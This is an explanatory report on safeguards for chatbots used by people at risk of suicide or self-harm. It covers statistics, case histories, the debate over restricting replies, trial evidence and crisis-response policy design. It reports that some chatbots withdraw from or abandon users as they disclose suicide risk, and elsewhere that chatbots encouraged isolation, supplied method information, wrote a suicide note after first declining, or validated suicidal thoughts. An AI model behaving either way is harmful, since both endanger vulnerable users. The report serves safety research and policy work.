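# Safeguards for conversational AI used by vulnerable people, including consent and user data controls

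## People at risk and the parts of a chatbot service

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever a person types, so they can try to answer almost anything. People use them for recipes, coursework and job applications. Many also tell them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, frightening beliefs or violence at home, and some have died by suicide after months of such conversations.

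Safeguards for these users are the measures a company takes to keep its chatbot from adding to a person's danger and, where it can, to connect that person with human help. They cover what the chatbot may say, how the company notices danger and whom it tells. Because few records are more sensitive than a transcript of someone's suicidal thoughts, the safeguards also cover who may read the conversations, how long the company keeps them and whether it may use them to train its next model.

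A vulnerable user is a person whose age, illness, crisis or isolation makes a harmful reply more likely to injure them. Some illnesses last a lifetime, but much vulnerability is temporary. Someone who asks about cooking one day may ask about dying a few days later, so a provider cannot rely on a single check at sign-up to identify vulnerable users.

### Levels of risk

Clinicians distinguish several states that worried laypeople tend to treat as one. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Suicidal ideation, or thoughts of suicide, is passive when a person wishes to be dead but does not intend to act, and active when the person thinks about ending their own life. Active ideation may include a plan, intent to act, both or neither. Preparing for suicide and attempting it go further than ideation.

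*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians, describes this range and adds two cautions. Self-injury and suicidality are distinct, but they often occur in the same people, and past self-injury is among the most reliable signs of later suicide risk. People also move back and forth along this range, towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation.

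Even trained people predict suicide badly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. People judged to be at low risk also die by suicide. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A very large low-risk group will produce many deaths even when staff assess risk well, so this figure is less damning than it looks, but a low-risk rating is clearly no reason to stop paying attention. A chatbot usually has less information than a clinician, with no medical history and no knowledge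 of earlier attempts unless the user mentions them.

Users may be at risk from psychosis, mania or domestic abuse as well as suicide. In psychosis a person loses touch with reality, for instance through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. In mania a person has abnormally high energy and confidence and may barely sleep. People in either state may not seem distressed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who cheerfully says they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. A filter that looks for talk of suicide would miss this message, and a model prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not agreement is warranted, might agree. In domestic abuse the danger comes from another person, who may also be able to read the chat history on the user's phone.

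### Why people confide in a chatbot

Part of the answer is that human help is scarce. Peart and colleagues cite figures from England and the United States. In England, only 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common mental health condition reported receiving medication or therapy. The British Medical Association estimated that about 1.7 million people there were waiting for mental health care in 2025. In the United States, 157 million people live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals.

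Cost is another reason some people turn to chatbots. Michigan Public's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* (2025) describes Kristen Johansson, whose counsellor of five years stopped taking insurance, which raised her price per session from $30 to $275. Six months later she had no therapist and was talking to ChatGPT every day. But only 19% of US adults who had used AI for health information of any kind named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. In *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a poll for the charity Mental Health UK, users most often gave ease of access as their reason (41%), ahead of long waits for treatment (24%) and discomfort at discussing mental health with friends or family (24%).

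That last reason matters more than one would guess from its percentage. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had a clinical screening interview with a virtual human on a screen. Those who believed the interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was controlling it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that people who have experienced a suicidal crisis may avoid helplines for fear that a call could bring police to the door or lead to an involuntary hospital stay. Privacy makes a chatbot dangerous for some users, because no one else learns of the risk, but it is also why they are willing to speak at all. Any safeguard that brings in other people has to take into account that it may make these users less willing to speak.

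Young people in particular keep this use to themselves. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one. In the United Kingdom, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* reports that 46% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health. Chatbots also serve people who are already in contact with the health system. In the RAND survey, young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to use chatbots for advice.

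### How many people

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week around 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once.

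Even a small share of a huge user base is a large number of people. MPR News, in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), applied the 0.15% to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people. Axios, in *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides*, quoted a conversion of the 0.07% into 560,000 people, which implies 800 million users. With that smaller user base, the suicide figure would be 1.2 million. Applying the October 2025 shares to a newer user count assumes that the shares have not changed, which is not guaranteed.

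The estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. OpenAI acknowledged this when it warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. Because the events are rare and an automated system has to find them, small errors matter a great deal. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in every thousand, those mistakes alone would come to 0.1% of users, or two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI did not say how large its error rate was or how far it had corrected for it. The 0.15% also counts only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who only hint or say nothing.

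A weekly share also doesn't measure how many different people are involved over a year, since they might be mostly the same people each week or mostly new ones. Nor does it measure how many went on to attempt suicide, or how many would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT causes suicidal thinking. The figures do show that OpenAI constantly has to deal with users who have suicidal thoughts, and that an error rate of one reply in a thousand would still affect many people in danger.

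Survey estimates of how many people use AI for mental health depend heavily on the question asked. Two nationally representative polls of US adults, taken within three months of each other, show the difference. KFF (2026) asked about using AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. George Mason University's poll, which OPEN MINDS reported in *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, asked about managing "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs" and found a share more than three times as large.

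| Survey | People asked | Date | Use of chatbots or other AI tools | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | February–March 2026 | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| OPEN MINDS | 507 US adults | December 2025 | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
| RAND | 1,009 people in the US aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
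| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over | October–November 2025 | Supporting mental health or wellbeing, regularly or occasionally | 37% |

Of these, the RAND result is probably the most useful for tracking change, because a similar RAND survey a year earlier found 13.1%. The later share is about the same as the 19.8% of young people who said they had received professional counselling. British attitudes look split. *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) reports a YouGov survey in which 59% of UK adults said they would never talk to a chatbot about their mental health, which is only just compatible with 37% already doing so. None of these surveys counted people at risk, because a person who asked for help with exam nerves and a person with a suicide plan would both answer "yes".

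### Three kinds of chatbot

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots for many tasks. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, are meant to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. *Four in five young people in the UK*, from Electronic Specifier, lists their usual features as human-like avatars, personalities that users can customise, and long-term memory. Mental health apps, such as Wysa and Woebot, have mental health support as their stated purpose.

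In the Mental Health UK poll, 66% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health had used a general-purpose one, and 29% had used a dedicated app. Users can also tell an assistant to act as a companion or therapist. A provider that designs its safeguards around a product's intended use will therefore miss much of how people actually use it.

General-use and companion chatbots differ in their commercial incentive to keep people engaged, though people disagree about how much. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told MPR News that the business model of general-use chatbots is to keep people engaged as long as possible, but OpenAI has written that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". There is less room for disagreement about companion chatbots, because their product is a continuing relationship.

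### Where a provider can act

Saltz and Leibowicz divide a chatbot service into the model, the product around it and the policy that governs both. Dividing the service further, roughly in the order a company builds it, makes the later choices easier to follow.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Unless the developer screens that text, it will include both crisis-line advice and pro-suicide forum posts. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on examples of good replies and on ratings of the model's own replies. Here the model learns most of how it responds to distressed users. For the 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians; some wrote ideal replies and others rated the model's. But behavior learned in fine-tuning can lapse, and OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of its safety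 training may degrade as a conversation grows long.

The system prompt contains instructions that the company places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. It may set a persona, rule out topics or supply a crisis number, and the company can rewrite it in minutes, whereas retraining the model takes far longer. The model may also receive other text along with the user's message, such as memories from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a new example called "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that the company keeps for a limited time so that the model can consider them in a later conversation.

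Classifiers are separate programs that score text for some property, in this case signs of self-harm risk. Depending on the score, the service can block a reply, pass the conversation to a more cautious model or alert a human. But OpenAI said in August 2025 that some content had got past its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

The interface is everything the user sees and uses, including a banner with a crisis line, a reminder to take a break, an age check, and the settings for consent and deletion. A crisis referral directs the user to a helpline, clinician, emergency service or trusted person, and most referrals appear either in the interface or in the chatbot's reply. Referrals usually name the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States, which people can call or text, and the Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

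The last parts are policy, meaning the written rules, and human review, meaning the people who read flagged conversations and have authority to act on them. In August 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could report imminent threats against other people to the police. The company was not referring cases of self-harm, citing user privacy.

Different companies sometimes control different parts of a chatbot service. Many smaller services rent a model from a large developer, so they choose the system prompt, the interface and the policy but have no influence over how the model was trained. Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard for use with its Llama models, but according to Saltz and Leibowicz, outside developers decide whether to turn on such protections.

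### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that he became intensely attached to one of these characters and increasingly isolated. The suit also alleges that in their final conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot urged him to come home to it. Peart and colleagues note that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits from several families over teenagers' suicides. The case raises questions about the age limits on companion chatbots and the design of their characters. If the suit is right, a crisis banner would have come late, because the attachment would have formed well before any message that could trigger one.

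Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and started to confide in it about suicidal thoughts a couple of months later, and it went on to give him information about methods and discourage him from telling his mother. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he also obtained information elsewhere, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

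Those two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can give a hundred correct referrals over several months and also give replies that it should never have given. OpenAI described this pattern in general terms on the day the suit began. It wrote that ChatGPT may point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent but, after many messages, eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The uncertainty here is about whether fine-tuning holds up through a long conversation and what a company does after its classifier raises a flag.

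Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Her parents chose not to sue, so the public account comes from them and from the chat log of nearly 1,800 pages that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with reporters. MPR News reports that Rottenberg used ChatGPT mostly as a personal assistant, but had also used a prompt circulating on Reddit to make it act as a therapist named Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and listed steps including seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. It at first declined to write a suicide note, but later wrote one.

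A lack of care does not explain Rottenberg's case, because she had a human therapist and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Neither knew that she was suicidal. Her mother, Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of Rottenberg's despair would have shown in her relationships with real people, and that she might still be alive. Nobody can test that, and it is also possible that Rottenberg would have told no one.

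Her case casts doubt on referral as a safeguard. Much of what ChatGPT told her about getting help met the standard that most companies set for themselves. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log, thought ChatGPT should have explored why the user did not want to tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said that a person with intent to die has to be connected to a human trained to assess suicide risk. Clinicians call this kind of direct connection a warm handoff, and ChatGPT had no way to make one in the winter of 2024–25.

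## The case for and against restricting replies about self-harm

People who argue about restricting what chatbots say about suicide and self-harm often have different rules in mind. A provider can forbid its chatbot from encouraging suicide, which includes praising it, presenting it as a solution or helping someone hide a plan. It can withhold information about methods. Or it can block the subject altogether, so that any mention of suicide produces only a crisis number. The first two rules, even together, still allow a chatbot to talk with someone about wanting to die.

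Companies differ most over whether a chatbot should stop discussing self-harm. In a comparison Saltz and Leibowicz compiled in February 2026, Google's approach for Gemini was to redirect users to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a message scored high for self-harm. OpenAI had ChatGPT give a referral, but also express empathy and suggest calming exercises.

### Encouragement

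The argument for banning replies that encourage self-harm is that chatbots can be persuasive. A chatbot adapts its replies to one person, can keep doing so for weeks, and tends to agree. Agreement from a trusted source can influence a person's decisions, so the provider has to prevent the chatbot from pushing someone who is unsure about staying alive towards death.

Peart and colleagues cite evidence for the first two of these claims. Across 11 widely used models, replies affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human replies did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating other people. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, people who talked to a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Neither study measured suicidal thoughts, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce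 them. The claim that people who trust a chatbot's advice could also be swayed by it about suicide is therefore an inference, though not a large one.

A second argument is that providers who know their product endangers people, and can easily change it, ought to do so. A novelist cannot tell which readers are suicidal, but OpenAI has published an estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and its classifiers sometimes identify which ones. Cansu Canca, a philosopher at Northeastern University, holds a version of this view. In the university's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, she says companies are reluctant to accept that their products are far more psychologically powerful than a tool for finding information. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) likewise counts protection from self-harm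 as part of the welfare that developers owe their users.

A provider may know that some of its users are in danger without knowing which ones. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI knew their son was in danger, because its system had repeatedly flagged his messages. Whether the provider knows who is at risk hardly matters for a ban on encouraging suicide, since no user loses anything of value when a chatbot declines to encourage it.

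An adult's right to make their own decisions is a weak argument against restricting replies about self-harm, because it doesn't oblige a company to encourage those decisions. Whether American courts treat a chatbot's output as protected speech is a separate legal question. It is still hard to decide which replies to restrict. A character in a story may want to die and argue for it well, and a model that acknowledges someone's despair can end up agreeing that things are hopeless.

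### Information about methods

One argument for restricting replies about self-harm is based on means restriction, the practice of making methods of suicide harder to reach. According to this argument, putting a method out of reach saves lives because many suicidal crises pass, and people who cannot use one method often do not turn to another. Information helps put a method within reach, so withholding it should save lives too.

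The evidence for restricting physical access to means of suicide is among the best in suicide prevention. Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by about 70% between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, while its government withdrew a series of especially dangerous products from sale. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide "hotspots"* (Pirkis et al., 2015) pooled studies of places where deaths had clustered and found that restricting access to means cut deaths there by around 90%. Most people who get through a crisis do not die by suicide later, which suggests that such measures do more than postpone deaths. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens et al., 2002) reviewed follow-up studies of people who had survived self-harm and found that about 2% had died by suicide after one year and somewhat more than 5% after nine.

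The argument is weakest where it applies findings about physical objects to information. None of those studies tested the effect of refusing to answer a question, and the information is still online after a chatbot refuses. However, unlike a web page, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and fit its answers to one person's circumstances. A refusal also at least delays the person, and much of the benefit of means restriction comes from delay. Restricting replies probably helps, but a good deal less than restricting physical access does.

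Research on news coverage is more relevant because it is about information. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues' *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020) pooled 31 studies. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Where the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide showed no such association. These studies compare whole populations before and after an event, so they can't show who read the reports, and a chatbot's answer doesn't involve a celebrity with whom the reader might identify. Still, the pattern supports leaving out methods, but not avoiding the subject of suicide altogether.

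The autonomy argument against withholding information is that competent adults may decide matters that mainly concern themselves, that they need information to do so, and that a software company has no standing to judge their reasons. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic statement of the underlying principle, but it excludes children and allows others to step in when a person is delirious or too agitated to reflect. A suicidal crisis often fits that description, and a chatbot can't reliably tell when it does, or whether it is talking to an adult. The argument is stronger for a terminally ill person in a country where assisted dying is legal. That person needs accurate information about the law, the procedure and the doctors involved, all of which a chatbot can give without describing a method.

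Many people ask about suicide for reasons other than wanting to harm themselves, including nurses, historians, crime novelists, parents making a home safer, and relatives trying to understand a coroner's report. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts one. These positions are largely compatible because a story seldom needs details that would work in real life. Similarly, a parent needs to know what to lock away. Withholding details is a greater loss to researchers who need them and to bereaved relatives, who may be trying to understand the method itself. A rule could meet some of these needs by permitting general explanation and withholding whatever would help someone act. However, providers can rarely check why a person is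 asking, so they have to judge a rule by its effect on everyone who might ask.

The argument from means restriction, if sound, applies to more than suicide. Northeastern University describes tests of eight chatbots across 16 conditions, in which most models kept to their restrictions on suicide and self-harm but gave detailed, potentially harmful information about eating disorders and illicit drugs. Annika Schoene, one of the researchers, asked why companies had not extended the same protection to those conditions. The argument doesn't explain the difference, but lawsuits and press coverage about suicide might.

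### Closing the subject

Advice from some mental health charities points towards the strictest rule, under which a chatbot gives a helpline number and stops. Mental Health UK's *Artificial Intelligence and mental health* states that AI cannot respond to crises such as suicidal ideation and may make them worse. The Mental Health Foundation's *What is the role of AI in supporting good mental health?* says AI is unsuitable for anyone in a mental health crisis, and directs people to health services and specialist helplines. Both are advising the public, but a provider could use their advice to argue for the rule on the grounds that trained people do better than a chatbot. A chatbot, the provider could say, can't assess risk reliably, its safeguards may weaken over a long conversation, and one bad reply could be fatal.

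Most of those premises are true, but the conclusion assumes the person will call. For users who are afraid to call a helpline, ending the conversation may end all contact. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful. They also quote researchers who call these "hard stops" a possible missed opportunity, and point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together.

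Over-refusal (declining a request that could safely have been answered) is not always outright. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a study in which five fictional clients disclosed seven known risk factors one after another, including a previous attempt and hopelessness, and the chatbot pulled back as the disclosures mounted. A human listener who did that would reinforce many suicidal people's belief that they are a burden.

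Restrictions on discussing suicide often rest on the fear that talking about it plants the idea, but research on human conversations gives little support for this. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking produced a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Media research has found harm from coverage of celebrity suicides, but also a protective effect from other stories. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2010) found that Austrian press reports about people who had considered suicide without acting on it were associated with lower suicide rates afterwards. The paper called this the Papageno effect, after the character in *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself. Randomised trials of stories of hope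 and recovery have since found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can produce the same effect, but it could not do so if it were barred from discussing suicide.

Another argument against restricting replies is that some users have no other help, and imperfect support is better than none. Waiting for care can be harmful. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of more than 14,000 people about NHS community mental health services, in which 42% said their mental health had deteriorated while they waited.

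Other users, though, may be turning to a chatbot in place of a person. BACP reports that 31% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of talking to a friend, and 20% instead of speaking to a therapist. The figures don't show how many of that 20% could have seen a therapist. A ban on discussing self-harm would push some of these users towards people who could help and leave others with no one, and a provider has no good way of telling the two groups apart in advance. This makes it important to know whether support from a chatbot helps.

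### What surveys and trials found

The Mental Health UK poll is the most quoted evidence, partly because both sides can use it. About 740 of its 2,000 respondents had used a chatbot for their mental health, and their answers were as follows.

| What users said about chatbots | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found them beneficial | 66% | 490 |
| Got useful information on managing suicidal thoughts, such as helplines | 21% | 155 |
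| Avoided a potential mental health crisis | 20% | 150 |
| Received harmful information around suicide | 11% | 80 |
| Had symptoms of psychosis triggered or made worse | 11% | 80 |
| Had self-harm or suicidal thoughts triggered | 9% | 65 |

Subtracting the harms from the benefits would be a mistake, because one person's relief doesn't cancel another's death. The individual figures may also be unreliable. Eighty people are 4% of the sample, while fewer than 1% of British adults have a psychotic disorder in a given year. Psychotic symptoms are more common than the disorder, but the gap suggests that some respondents read the question loosely or answered without much thought. If so, the 20% figure for people who said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis is probably too high for the same reason. None of these people could know what would have happened without the chatbot.

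Randomised trials deal with that problem by giving the chatbot to some people and not to others. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. They assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of prompted use or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in symptoms among users with depression. That figure compares users with their own earlier scores, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without the chatbot.

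During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal ideation, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. The trial's result therefore applies to a chatbot monitored by staff, and ChatGPT's users have no comparable supervision.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which compared Kai, another therapy chatbot, with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list among 977 distressed university students in Israel. After 12 weeks, anxiety in the Kai group was about two points lower than in either comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 21. Less than half of that gap came from improvement among Kai users, whose average score fell by 0.9 points, while the average in each of the other groups rose by 1.2. Group therapy did no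 better than the waiting list for anxiety, so it was a weak comparison. Kai may still have protected students during a stressful period. Lonely students used it about twice as much as others and improved more, which gives some support to the argument about people without other help.

But the researchers excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and clinicians reviewed messages that the system flagged as risky. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events among 336 Kai users. It appears to cover the same trial, though it counts slightly more students. Even with no events in a group of that size, the true rate could be as high as about one in 110. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the investigators thought the chatbot was best suited to early intervention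 or to use alongside other care.

Few trials have tested the products that most people use. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Compared with no intervention, both chatbots lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation, with no significant difference between the two. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The pilot was small and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

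Pooled trials suggest a modest benefit. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 trials and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, but estimated that a new trial could find anything from clear harm to very large benefit. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a later meta-analysis of 20 trials, which found an effect of 0.21 on depression and no significant effect on anxiety, and rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias. Under a stricter statistical test, even the depression result was compatible with zero. Reviews of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on thoughts and habits, report larger effects on depression, of 0.55 (Gong, 2026) and 0.40 (*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots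 for anxiety and depression*). *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

These trials weaken the claim that chatbots can only harm people in distress. They provide much less evidence about people in a suicidal crisis, because several trials excluded these people or used human reviewers to protect them, and the trials did not measure deaths.

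### Why nobody can count the deaths

Lawsuits can't show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. A complaint gives one side's account of how a death is connected to a chat log, and many cases settle before a court decides. Because these lawsuits are filed after a death, court records don't include any lives that chatbots save.

With this many users, some suicides will also follow chatbot use by coincidence. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries, but it must be large, and many of those people will have used ChatGPT shortly before they died. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be roughly 800 more or fewer deaths a year, and either change would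 be consistent with a few dozen lawsuits.

Surveys leave out people who have died. They also can't show whether chatbot use worsens distress or people in worse distress use chatbots more. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which heavier daily users reported more loneliness. The participants chose how much to use the assistant, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review catalogued 22 types of harm and concluded that it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how much they affect users.

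A randomised trial could in principle settle whether restricting replies affects the suicide rate, but it would have to be very large because suicide is rare. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference in suicides over a year in the general population, researchers would need nearly four million people in each group. Among people at high risk, using Litman's figure of three or four deaths per hundred over a couple of years, about 10,000 in each group would be enough. Counting suicide attempts treated in hospital would reduce the numbers further, since attempts are far more common than deaths.

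Such a trial would not need to deny anyone a chatbot. A provider could randomly assign users to one of two policies that clinicians consider acceptable, such as giving a crisis number and stopping, or giving the number and continuing to talk. Independent researchers would then link consenting users to hospital and death records. A company already introducing a new safeguard could do much the same by releasing it in stages to randomly chosen groups of users. Either design would measure the effect of the policy, which is what the provider has to choose, but not the effect of chatbots as a whole.

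Where randomisation is impossible, researchers could compare people who died by suicide with similar people who did not, using chat logs that families and users agree to share. They would have to match the two groups closely on earlier illness and past attempts, or they would be measuring how distressed people were before they opened the chatbot. Researchers could also compare outcomes around sudden changes, such as a long outage or a country blocking a service, which alter people's access for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. Most of these designs need conversation records or usage data that only the companies hold.

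## Writing the rules for replies to a person in crisis

Providers can't wait for trials of that size before deciding what their chatbots should say. They set out their decisions in a written policy, which the people who write and rate example replies during fine-tuning can use as a guide. OpenAI publishes such a policy, the Model Spec, and explains its purpose in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

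Nearly all leading chatbots now give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide. Their replies start to differ when the user turns the helpline down, only hints at wanting to die, or asks about something else. The policy has to cover those situations too, so "Show empathy and offer resources" would be a poor policy on its own.

### What a chatbot can borrow from clinicians

Clinicians ask about suicide directly, and Dazzi and colleagues found no sign in the studies they reviewed that asking plants the idea. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) also cites a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of research, which found that interventions explicitly targeting suicidality worked better than those that avoided discussing it. People delivered most of those interventions, so the finding may not fully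 apply to chatbots. Still, it supports a rule that when someone writes that they can't go on, the chatbot should ask whether they are thinking of killing themselves.

The answer helps show how serious the danger is. Many clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which runs from a wish to be dead (level 1) through general thoughts of suicide (level 2) to some intent to act (levels 4 and 5). A policy can use the same levels so that policy writers, the clinicians who rate replies and the engineers all mean the same thing by "high risk".

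The Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) programme trains people with no clinical background to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz compare it to CPR, and report that someone they consulted asked whether chatbots might play the same role. The comparison is fair, since QPR volunteers aren't expected to provide treatment. Persuading is the hard part, because a person who refuses help usually has a reason, such as the cost, a bad experience in hospital or fear of the police, and a helper who never asks for the reason can only repeat the offer.

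Even good persuasion may achieve less than hoped. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of programmes that encourage people to seek help for depression and anxiety. The programmes improved attitudes to seeking help, but on average they did not get more people to seek it.

A safety plan lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to and emergency contacts, along with steps to put means of suicide out of reach. A chatbot can help the user draft a rough version by asking what has got them through bad nights before and who could sit with them this evening. It can also suggest, without listing examples, that someone else look after anything they might use to hurt themselves. But nobody will check whether the user followed the plan, and they may never reopen the chat. The policy should therefore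 have the chatbot suggest saving the plan and showing it to someone.

Good clinicians also accept a patient's pain while questioning the conclusions the patient draws from it. Saltz and Leibowicz give the example of a clinician who invites a patient who feels like a burden to look at the evidence for that together. For a chatbot, the rule might be to agree with the feeling but never with the hopeless conclusion. It could say "You sound exhausted, and after this year I can see why," but not the equally warm "I can see why you'd want it to be over."

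Some recent models still get this wrong. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares four general-purpose models' replies to a simulated teenage girl who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked about her safety at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, with no referral. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts; its reply would pass any test that only looked for a phone number. These are illustrative cases from a single run, so they don't show how often each model fails.

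People who injure themselves without suicidal intent need different advice from people with suicidal thoughts. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments, teaches people who self-injure other ways to bear intense distress, such as paced breathing and muscle relaxation, while acknowledging what the self-injury does for them. For suicidal thoughts, the therapy may call for more intensive safety planning. A policy that sends both groups the same suicide helpline message treats many people who have no wish to die as if they were suicidal.

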